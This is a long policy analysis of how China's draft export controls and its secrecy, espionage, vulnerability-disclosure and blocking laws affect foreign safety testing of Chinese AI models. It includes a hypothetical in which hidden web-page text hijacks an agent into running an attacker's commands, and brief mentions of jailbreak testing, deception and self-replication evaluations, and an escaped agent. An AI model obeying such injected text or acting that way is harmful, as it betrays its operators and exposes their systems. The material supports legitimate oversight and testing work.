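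A model has many chances to qualify because there are so many lists. If it had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the top ten in each of ten unrelated rankings, it would have a 65% chance of doing so in at least one. Real rankings overlap, which lowers the figure, but officials would still have many lists to choose from.

According to Greenberg Traurig, whether a model needs an export licence depends on its rank at the time of export. The September version of Qwen 3.8 Max fell ten places in five weeks, while the two stages of an ordinary licence application can take nine weeks. A developer could therefore apply for a licence because of a ranking that its model no longer holds when the licence is granted.

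A model that nobody outside the company has used normally has no public rank, because Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes. For a test before release, the number of parameters and the training data would usually matter more than rank, unless officials treated the new model as a version of one already ranked.

The mention of safety performance could give Chinese developers a reason to avoid foreign safety tests, or to delay them until they have delivered the model to customers. Suppose an institute such as AISI published a ranking of how well models resist jailbreaks, and a small Chinese model came eighth. If MOFCOM counted the institute as a mainstream testing organisation, the developer might then need a licence to export the model's weights or code, whereas coming eleventh in that ranking would not have triggered the requirement.

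The effect on flagship models would probably be small, because many will meet another criterion anyway and a good safety record helps to sell a model. The effect could be greater for smaller models with strong safeguards. An institute could reduce the problem by publishing grades instead of rankings, but that would make it harder for buyers to compare developers on safety. MOFCOM could remove the incentive by deleting safety performance from the list of criteria.

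### Cyber tools, agents and detectors

The draft treats attack tools more strictly than tools with a defensive use. It would prohibit AI technology for generating malicious code and altering it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it meets specified benchmarks. Defenders use such tools to repair their systems, but attackers can use them too.

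A general-purpose model may be able to do both. As Akin describes it, the prohibited entry depends partly on what a technology can do, so a foreign test showing that a model can write working, evasive malware might serve as evidence that the ban applies. Such a ban would be hard to apply consistently to general-purpose models, and the final wording may limit it to specialised tools. Until that is clear, developers have a reason to remove cyber abilities before release, as Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly done. A tester would need the version from before the removal for comparison, but that version is the most likely to fall under the prohibition.

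The draft has separate entries for AI agents. It would restrict technology for planning tasks, coordinating several agents, using tools and making strategic decisions against other parties. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that the thresholds concern how deeply the agent can carry out a task, how accurate it is, how often it succeeds and how well it can operate a computer system. An agent above the thresholds would be prohibited if its developer intended it specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

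These entries could affect a tester that asks for a developer's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its progress. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated Chinese models because it had not tuned its set-up to them, and using the developer's scaffold would help to correct that. If the scaffold contained listed agent technology, the developer would need a licence to share it. AISI could build its own scaffold without a licence, but its results would be less certain.

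The draft also controls some tools that make AI safer. Systems for detecting AI-generated media would need a licence if they reach 98% accuracy and 98% recall (the share of all fakes they catch). The draft would prohibit the export of certain systems that mainly protect China's cross-border network data if they reach a 95% threshold. A foreign institute that wanted to run one of China's best detectors on its own collection of fake videos could therefore face tighter rules than one that wanted a less accurate detector.

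### Which kinds of access would need a licence

The table applies MOFCOM's explanation of the draft, and Greenberg Traurig's reading of it, to the ways a tester might work with a large model.

| Form of access | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | Outside the large-model controls |
| Lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the large-model controls, but "lightweight" has no definition |
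| Weights, code or methods already public | Outside the AI entries |
| First open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible if the risks are relatively controllable |
| Joint research using overseas resources | Automatic licence |
| Work on international standards | Automatic licence |
| Restricted weights, checkpoints or code handed to a foreign institute | Ordinary licence, unless the transfer qualifies for one of the automatic licences above |
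| Prohibited technology, such as a model trained on core data | No licence available |

MOFCOM says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it files. Greenberg Traurig points out that the procedure and exact conditions still need to be defined.

The draft mentions safety performance in its definition of world-leading models but does not list safety testing among the activities that qualify for easier treatment. To get that treatment, a tester has to fit its work into a category written for another activity.

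API access looks like the most promising route for foreign testing. MOFCOM's exclusion does not distinguish between released and unreleased models, so a developer could apparently let an institute query a model weeks before launch without an export licence. The institute could warn the developer of problems in time to delay the release. The developer could also switch off its filters for the institute's account, so that the institute could test the model's own refusals. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that technical documents or model files supplied alongside the service need their own assessment. The exclusion refers to restricted models, so it offers no assurance about a model trained on core data.

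For tests that need the weights, the developer could place the model on its own cloud in a third country, such as Singapore. The institute would send in its fine-tuning data and measurement software, the developer would run them, and only the results would leave the cloud. The developer might get an automatic licence because it would keep control of the model throughout. But if the institute's staff could copy the weights, officials might treat the test as a transfer to a foreign party. For commercial services, Greenberg Traurig similarly advises companies to document what actually moves, because calling something a service does not settle whether it counts as a transfer.

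Joint research is a less certain option. An institute's computers and staff might count as overseas resources, but a test in which one side evaluates the other's product is not obviously joint research. The developer would need MOFCOM to confirm that the test qualifies before relying on an automatic licence.

MOFCOM also promises more help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, including capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. A member country's safety institute could argue that shared testing counts as one of these forms of cooperation.

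Two provisions in the biomedical part of the draft could be the basis for better rules on AI safety testing. The first would let a company get an automatic licence for a foreign partner to use certain restricted technologies for discovering drug targets, while the company keeps ownership. A safety test is similar, because the institute uses the weights for a limited time and the developer still owns them. Xinhua also reports a second provision, which would grant automatic licences for restricted biomedical technology needed in public-health emergencies or humanitarian relief. The AI list has no equivalent for urgent safety problems, such as when criminals begin to exploit a flaw in a widely used model.

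### Security, commercial protection or leverage?

MOFCOM discussed controls with companies well before it published the draft. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the ministry was consulting major AI and semiconductor firms about controls on advanced technology, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). In October the ministry said it had considered the views of research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Large developers therefore probably had some warning of the controls, though they may not have agreed with them.

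MOFCOM cites the risk of misuse, and stresses that the revision is routine, targets no particular country and would leave most AI technology free to export. It also promises to remove technologies from the Catalogue as they become outdated. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts and industry experts who say the revision is also meant to keep core technologies from leaving China.

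In ChinaTalk's reading, the controls on frontier models and chip design mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, while those on training data and cyber abilities mainly protect the state. Chinese leaders may not separate these aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

Others see the draft as a source of bargaining power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules: Digging For Leverage* (2026) extends that argument to the other controls of October 2026, such as those on tunnel-boring machines, whose customs clearance China had earlier slowed for buyers in India. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, interprets the AI, biomedical and solar controls similarly but approves of them, saying they give China leverage to match American controls on semiconductors.

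The risk of misuse is a good reason for the ban on malicious-code technology but a weaker explanation for the rules on large models, because the draft makes it easier to publish a model worldwide than to lend it to one foreign institute. Lending the weights to an institute for a month, under a contract and on a secure server, would pose much less risk of misuse than a public release, which cannot be reversed.

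Commercial and diplomatic aims better explain the difference. Open releases have won Chinese developers users around the world, while giving a foreign government private access brings them little business and may expose their methods. The controls could still have a safety benefit, since officials would learn of a powerful model before its release and could refuse to treat it as routine. MOFCOM may also have overlooked safety institutes, since it based its list of activities that qualify for easier treatment mainly on what companies already do abroad.

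## Testing inside China and sending the findings abroad

A foreign institute could request a test in China and receive only the results. The weights and logs would stay on the developer's servers, which would avoid most of the licensing questions. Watching the test by remote login would still count as a data export, however, and Chinese laws on state secrets, espionage and software flaws apply even when no file leaves the country.

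### Three ways to run the test

The institute could send its own staff to the developer's offices to run tests on the developer's machines. The staff would see the model's raw answers and could follow up an odd result the same day.

Alternatively, a Chinese testing body could run tests that both sides had agreed on. The institute would have to hand over its questions, including some about pathogens or cyberattacks that it might not want another government to see. To check part of the work, it could ask the Chinese body to run the same tests on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which the institute can test at home. If the scores match, the Chinese body probably set up the tests correctly. If the developer later publishes the new model's weights, the institute can repeat all the tests itself.

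In parallel testing, each country tests models within its own borders by the same written method, and the two sides compare scores. This requires the least access, but neither side can check the other's scores unless both also test a public model.

| Arrangement | What the foreign institute must trust | What the Chinese side must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff on site | The machine is running the real model, which technical methods can partly prove | The visitors will not take home the developer's methods |
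| Chinese body runs agreed tests | The body tested the right model, changed nothing and reported every failure | The institute will describe the results fairly |
| Parallel tests | The other side's scores are honest | The other side's scores are honest |

Honest teams will also get slightly different scores. Suppose each team draws *n* tasks at random from the same large pool, and the model solves a share *p* of such tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

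SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n).

If a model solves half the tasks and each team uses 200 tasks, the teams' scores could easily differ by up to about 10 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 tasks each, that figure falls to about 4 points. The teams should agree beforehand how large a gap would lead them to look for an error or a swapped model.

### Joint tests by other governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the closest precedent for parallel testing. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, and it ran three joint exercises in its first year. China is not a member. The network changed its name in late 2025 to emphasize measurement and evaluation.

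| Exercise | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese |
| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

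The first two exercises used American and French models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes could compare methods without asking a developer for private material. A Chinese laboratory could repeat those tests without joining the network, and foreign institutes could run them on a public Chinese model. Such an exercise would show whether the two sides measure the same thing before either asks for access to an unreleased model.

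### Possible Chinese partners

The China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It could help a foreign institute find the right laboratory, but one of its members would probably have to run the tests.

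Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published some of the most relevant work. In July 2025 it released a risk-management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found none over a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The tested models are now well behind the frontier. The laboratory also builds its own models, so other companies might not want it to examine their unreleased ones.

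Concordia AI has since started a public platform that tracks the risks of leading models. As a private organisation, it may be easier for a foreign institute to work with, but it has no power to demand unreleased weights. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which runs AI safety benchmarks, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and may have more influence over developers. Another state body, the China Information Security Assessment Center, tests the security of IT products. Foreign researchers widely regard it as part of the Ministry of State Security, which would make it a difficult partner for a British or American institute.

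The partner may also need ethics approval. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures covering AI research in China that poses possible risks to things such as life, health or public order. A test of whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen could fall under them. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the application must describe the staff, funding, data sources, algorithms and testing methods, so the reviewers would learn much about how the foreign institute works. They have 30 days to decide, and activities on a special list then need a review by outside experts, which can take another 30 days. The measures also promise support for testing services and for international exchange on AI ethics, which a developer could cite in favour of a joint test.

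### State secrets and "work secrets"

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which took effect in revised form on 1 May 2024, allows officials to classify information in fields that include science and technology. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the changes mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to secrets, but that multinationals dealing with those agencies and companies also need to take care. An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to contain state secrets. The risk is greater if the developer has adapted the model for the army or police, or if its logs include their work.

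Article 64 of the law also introduced a duty for agencies and related entities to protect "work secrets". This is information they produce or obtain in their official functions that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. The duty could affect the choice of partner, because a state testing centre's report on a model's weaknesses might be a work secret if the centre counts as a related entity, while the same report from a private laboratory probably would not be.

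Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much the law threatens foreigners. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) argues that the law is still ambiguous, which leaves officials discretion over whom to prosecute. It also notes that a Communist Party group decides what counts as a state secret and who may disclose it. Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (2024) considers the alarm exaggerated, because the rules on work secrets are aimed at officials and leave the details to later regulations. The revised law also requires officials to keep the scope of secrecy "necessary and reasonable", and lets them mark exactly which passages in a document are secret.

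Those points would help a tester whose partner is willing to mark and remove one passage instead of withholding a whole report. They would help less against an official who wants to stop a test, because the tester cannot know in advance what that official will classify. Geotechnopolit accepts that the boundaries of work secrets are unclear and that foreign companies have valid concerns.

Staff who handle state secrets also face travel limits. For a set period after leaving such a post, they may leave the mainland only as the rules allow. A Chinese engineer who had moved from a secret project to a joint safety test might therefore be unable to present the results in London.

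### Espionage law

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, defines espionage to include stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing documents, data or other materials related to national security and interests, whether or not they are classified. Foreign organisations that are not intelligence agencies can also commit this offence. Investigators may inspect electronic devices, and the authorities can stop suspects from leaving the country.

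A test that the developer and the competent authorities have approved should not meet this definition. The risk is in going beyond what they approved. For example, a visitor with permission to question a model might ask an engineer which chips trained it and which government departments use it. The visitor may only want to interpret a score, but the questions could look like intelligence gathering, especially if the visitor works for a foreign government. Written permission should therefore list the approved tests, the topics staff may discuss and the notes visitors may take home.

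The risk of detention makes on-site testing the hardest of the three arrangements to staff. An institute could more easily accept a legal dispute over a report than the detention of an employee.

### Reporting software flaws

China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities in network products restrict what testers may do with the flaws they find. Digital Policy Alert lists them as in force since 1 September 2021. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that learns of a flaw in a product it provides must report it to MIIT within two days. It must also arrange a fix, tell the supplier of any faulty component and warn customers who need to act.

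People and organisations that look for flaws have different duties:

- They may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it. If they think an early warning is necessary, they must assess it with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which handle publication.
- They may not give undisclosed flaws to organisations or individuals overseas, except the product's own provider.
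- They may not publish tools made specifically to exploit a flaw.
- When they do publish a flaw, they must publish the remedy with it.

The authorities can fine an organisation 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) if it refuses to correct a breach or causes serious harm. They can also suspend its business, which would worry a testing laboratory more.

The rules apply to software and hardware, so they cover a bug in the program that runs a model. It is less clear whether they cover a jailbreak, which exploits what the model has learned and may involve no coding error. A cautious Chinese partner would probably treat a serious jailbreak as a vulnerability until MIIT said otherwise.

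The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* objects that the Chinese government learns of flaws before others do and could use them for spying until the provider releases a fix. This concern is reasonable because the deadline is two days and many flaws take much longer to repair. The article also says that nobody may publish a flaw until the authorities have assessed it. According to Duan and Xie, that requirement applies to publication before a fix, and afterwards researchers need special permission only during major national events. Security researchers elsewhere also commonly wait for a fix before publishing. The ban on telling foreign organisations about flaws is the larger obstacle to a joint test.

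### An example: a serious flaw in an unreleased model

Suppose a Chinese laboratory and a foreign institute test an unreleased AI agent on the developer's servers. A Chinese member of the team discovers that hidden text on a web page can make the agent run an attacker's commands on the server. The cause is a bug in the software that connects the agent to its tools, and the developer already sells a product that uses the same software.

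| Time | Permitted or required step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The finder tells the developer but keeps the details from foreign colleagues |
| Within two days | The developer reports the flaw to MIIT |
| During the repair | The developer tells the supplier of the faulty component, even if the supplier is abroad, and warns customers who need to act |
| Before a fix, if the danger is urgent | The team and developer assess the flaw together and ask MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security to handle a public warning |
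| After a fix | The team publishes the flaw and the remedy together, without a ready-made attack tool |

If the bug affected only the unreleased agent, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report the bug within two days, because that duty concerns products the developer provides. The same argument might exempt the team from the ban on telling foreigners about the bug. Neither point is certain, and the developer would have little to gain from testing either argument.

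The first step would be awkward in a joint team, because its members normally work on the same screens. A foreign tester who found the flaw would already know about it, but reporting it to the institute's headquarters would probably still count as giving it to an overseas organisation. A Chinese fine would be hard to enforce against the tester once they had returned home, but the Chinese partner would still be exposed to one. The two sides could reduce the problem by asking MIIT before the test to confirm in writing that named foreign team members may see any flaws the team finds.

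The foreign institute could learn that the same attack works on an American agent. The exception for providers should then let the team tell the American company about the flaw in its own product. It would not let the team tell AISI or CAISI, even if the institute wanted to check other companies' agents for the same weakness.

Before the flaw is fixed, the institute might be able to publish an overall result, such as the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded, if the wording gave attackers no clue to the flaw. The rules do not clearly exempt such summaries, so the contract should say who approves them and how quickly. It should also stop the developer from using the approval process to suppress a bad score. After the fix, the institute could describe the flaw in full unless an authority had classified it, for instance because the army used the affected product.

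The arrangement would still have some safety value even if publication took months, because the developer would know about the flaw before release and could delay the launch. But the foreign institute could not warn its own government in the meantime, and providing such warnings is one of its main reasons for testing foreign models.

### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between governments could settle some of these questions before a test begins. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first round in September, and the two sides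 set the next for 27 November.

Bessent came closest to promising cooperation on testing. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries could do this by comparing written methods, without either giving the other access to its models.

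Chinese accounts put more weight on other subjects. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three possible aims for the November round, none of them joint testing: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international discussion in which China takes full part. Common grades would help testers, because two countries cannot easily compare their measurements of severe loss of control if they disagree about what counts as one.

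The incident channel would be a poor substitute. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. The channel might carry a warning about an escaped AI agent attacking American servers, but a flaw in a model still in the laboratory may not count as an incident. Neither government has announced that a report through the channel would be exempt from China's vulnerability rules.

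According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. An institute would need firmer terms before sending staff to China. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Joint tests would fit naturally into an agreement on that subject.

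United Daily News reports that the two governments prepared the dialogue within their trade talks. This could help testers, because MOFCOM takes part in those talks and also decides on technology exports. But the governments could also end up trading access to models for concessions on chips or tariffs. The United States has also limited foreigners' use of AI models. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction later lifted. A Chinese request to test an unreleased American model in return would probably meet strong resistance in Washington.

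### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and works to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and the news site Arab48 also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries. Neither report lists the United States or Britain among the founders.

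In its October statement, MOFCOM promises members easier technology exports but does not explain how they would be made easier or mention safety tests. The aims Xinhua describes are broad enough to include testing, but Xinhua reports no testing programme, shared laboratory or right to examine members' models.

If an institute in Brazil or Indonesia got the easier treatment for a joint test, that would set a useful precedent, but it would not let AISI or CAISI avoid the controls. Under interim registration, the developer would have to disclose any plan to pass the model on.

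## When a foreign authority demands access

A developer can turn down a voluntary test without giving a reason, but some foreign authorities can order a company to produce records or give access to its model, and can fine it for refusing. A developer that obeys such an order without Chinese approval may violate China's blocking rules.

### The blocking rules

In the National People's Congress' English text, Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under Chinese law and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. It also bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" unless the competent Chinese authority approves. Article 41 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*,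 in DigiChina's translation, sets the same rule for personal information.

The approval requirement depends on who receives the data, not how sensitive they are. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that Article 36 appears to cover every type of data, not just important and core data. A developer might be free to send a log of server temperatures to a university in London but need approval to send the same log to a prosecutor there.

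Article 36 also depends on where the weights are stored, so it does not affect weights that an institute downloads from a server outside China. It probably does not cover a copy that the developer's Singapore office already holds, but a parent company that moved files there just to answer a foreign order would be taking a risk.

Gibson Dunn (2021) points out that the law neither identifies the authority that can grant approval nor outlines a procedure for getting it. France's own blocking statute has a clearer system. Since 2022, French companies have reported foreign demands to a single office in the economy ministry, which gives an opinion within a month.

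The clause on treaties is of little help to testers. China and the United States have had a mutual assistance agreement since 2001, but it covers criminal cases, not safety tests. Even in criminal investigations it has worked poorly. In 2019 three Chinese banks argued that American prosecutors should use the agreement to request their records instead of issuing subpoenas. The American courts doubted that such a request would succeed and imposed contempt fines of $50,000 a day.

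Jones Day takes the reciprocity clause to suggest that Chinese officials will consider how the other country has treated China's requests. An American demand for records about a Chinese model could therefore lead to a Chinese demand for records about an American one. Europe would also struggle to offer full reciprocity, because Article 48 of its General Data Protection Regulation restricts giving personal data to foreign courts and authorities without an international agreement.

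Under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, a company that hands over data without approval faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan (up to about $700,000), and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the responsible employees up to 500,000 yuan. If the data include personal information, the maximum for a grave breach is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of annual revenue.

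### Is a safety institute a law-enforcement body?

Neither law defines "judicial or law enforcement". The Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, also covers administrative regulators such as tax and market inspectors. Borak reported in the South China Morning Post that the penalty clause, which lawmakers added while drafting the Data Security Law, targeted companies that gave data to foreign police, courts and investigators.

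The UK AI Security Institute is probably outside the rules because it is a research body inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and cannot compel a company to do anything or fine it for refusing. But in February 2025 it announced a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing. If the institute passed a Chinese user's conversations to the police, Chinese officials could argue that the developer had given them to a law-enforcement body through the institute. A contract that forbids such sharing would reduce the risk.

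It is harder to say whether Article 36 covers CAISI. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, and it tests American models under voluntary agreements. But the institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose agents investigate breaches of American export controls. If a Chinese developer gave CAISI the records of a training cluster, and they listed American chips that the developer could not lawfully have bought, CAISI would hold evidence for a case that the Bureau could bring. A developer with such chips would have good reason to refuse whether or not Article 36 applies.

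The European Union's AI Office is the most likely of the three to count as an enforcement body. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

| Body | Power over developers | Probable status under the blocking rules |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Outside, unless it acts for the police or another enforcement agency |
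| CAISI | None of its own, but its department enforces export controls | Uncertain |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines | Probably inside |

These are interpretations, and a Chinese official could disagree. A developer planning to work with AISI or CAISI would want a written answer from a Chinese regulator, but it might not find one willing to give it.

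### What the AI Office can ask for

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in China's October 2026 draft. The largest Chinese training runs would probably exceed the European threshold. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

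The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

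The documentation would provide some of the information that testing public weights does not. It must describe where the training data came from, how the developer selected them and how much computation training used.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. The €15 million is more than 20 times the largest fine for a company under Article 48 of China's Data Security Law. A Chinese developer may still fear the Chinese government more, because it can survive losing its European customers but not its Chinese licences.

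Suppose the AI Office asks a developer in Beijing for the technical documentation, access to the model without its safety filters, and the source code and logs from the training run.

| Request | Where the material is | Conflict with Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The developer's representative in the EU must keep a copy | Small at this stage, but sending the copy to Europe may have needed clearance |
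| Access without filters | The developer could run the model on a server in Europe | Small if the AI Office only sends prompts and reads answers |
| Source code and logs | Only in China | Article 36 approval, and perhaps a technology-export licence |

The first two requests would let the AI Office check much of what the developer claims about the model's behaviour, but not confirm its training history, because the developer writes the documentation itself.

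### Nuctech's mailboxes

The closest court case so far concerns company email. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The regulation lets the Commission investigate whether foreign government money distorts competition in Europe. The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several Chinese employees. Nuctech replied that the emails were on its parent company's servers in China and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, citing Article 36, Article 41 and China's law on state secrets.

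In August 2024, the president of the EU General Court refused Nuctech's request in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission*. He reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information held outside the EU, since companies could otherwise avoid investigation by storing their data abroad. He added that EU law, not Chinese law, determined whether the Commission's demand was valid.

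Nuctech had also argued its case badly. It had not explained why Chinese law bound its European subsidiaries or why they could not open the mailboxes from their own laptops. It also had not shown that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission, and it had not suggested a lawful alternative. A better-prepared developer might have more success, but the order gives little reason to think that citing Article 36 will be enough.

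The order was only provisional. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus* (Crofts, 2026) reports that at the main hearing in April 2026 the company defended its freedom to organise its computer systems, while the Commission argued that firms active in Europe must not obstruct its investigations. By then the dispute covered 21 mailboxes. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* describes both the lawsuit and the subsidy investigation as still open after the hearing, more than two years after the inspection. A model test could not wait that long, given that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2.

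### The 2026 regulation and JD.com

China strengthened its position in April 2026 with a regulation against what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. The justice ministry leads in deciding whether a foreign measure is improper. Under Article 6, as translated in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), officials consider whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's security or the rights of its citizens and companies. They may also consider "other factors".

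Once the ministry has made such a finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help others do so. A Chinese company with special circumstances can apply for permission to comply within a set scope. According to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies can also apply, but it is unclear how often the authorities will grant permission. Authorities can order a company to stop complying with the foreign measure and restrict its trade and data exports if it continues. They can also put foreign organisations that promote or carry out such measures on a "Malicious Entity List" and freeze their assets in China.

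The regulation also allows lawsuits. If a developer's European subsidiary gave the AI Office records about a Chinese cloud supplier after the demand for them had been found improper, the supplier could sue in a Chinese court for any harm. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* notes that the regulation does not list which foreign measures are improper, so each one requires a separate decision.

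The ministry first used these powers on 15 May 2026, against the Commission's demands in the Nuctech case. It used them again on 19 August in the case of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy for $2.5 billion. The Commission was investigating whether Chinese subsidies had helped JD.com make its offer. According to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe*, the ministry objected that the EU had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China, and its ban took effect immediately.

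The ban did not stop the investigation. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that the rules treat all companies in the EU alike and that EU courts can review the final decision (finanzen.at, *EU-Untersuchung wegen JD.com-Deal*, 2026). On 3 November the Commission approved the purchase subject to ten-year conditions, including a promise to offer JD.com's logistics services to competing retailers on equal terms.

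It is not clear how JD.com satisfied both sides. Mayer Brown's *Sharing The Subsidised Advantage* (2026) notes that the Commission had not yet published its full decision. The Commission had sent JD.com its formal objections in July, before the ban, so it may already have had most of the evidence it needed. JD.com may also have supplied information from outside China or obtained permission from the ministry.

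JD.com needed the Commission's approval to complete its purchase, while Nuctech was trying to end an investigation. An AI developer with many paying customers in Europe would be more like JD.com. A developer that mostly publishes model weights for free would have less to lose by refusing access.

Both Chinese findings concern particular investigations, so they do not automatically forbid cooperation with the AI Office. Under Article 4 of the same regulation, the country also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China. Europe could use similar reasoning to justify testing a model that Europeans use. It would have a better case for a narrow request about that model than for a broad search of the developer's files in China.

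### The developer's options

A Chinese developer that receives a demand from the AI Office could first offer the documents already in Europe and API access from a European server. The AI Act allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making a formal request. The developer could use this dialogue to explain which files are only in China and to suggest other evidence.

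The developer should apply early for Chinese permission to share the remaining files. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* concludes from the Nuctech order that companies may need to seek exemptions in China or risk sanctions in both the EU and China. Even a refusal would help the developer show European judges that it had tried to comply. But Article 36 sets no deadline for Chinese authorities to answer, and the AI Office does not have to wait indefinitely.

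The developer could also withdraw from the EU. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models already exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Such a clause may spare the developer some legal duties, but it does not prevent people in those places from downloading the weights. Europeans could end up still using the model with no developer willing to answer questions about it.

### DeepSeek and the privacy regulators

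Two privacy regulators questioned DeepSeek in early 2025, after its chatbot became popular worldwide. On 28 January Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, gave the company 20 days to explain what personal data it collected, whether it stored that data in China and what information it had used to train its models. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

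The order put pressure on the company but produced no information about training. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the open weights or use them through another company's service.

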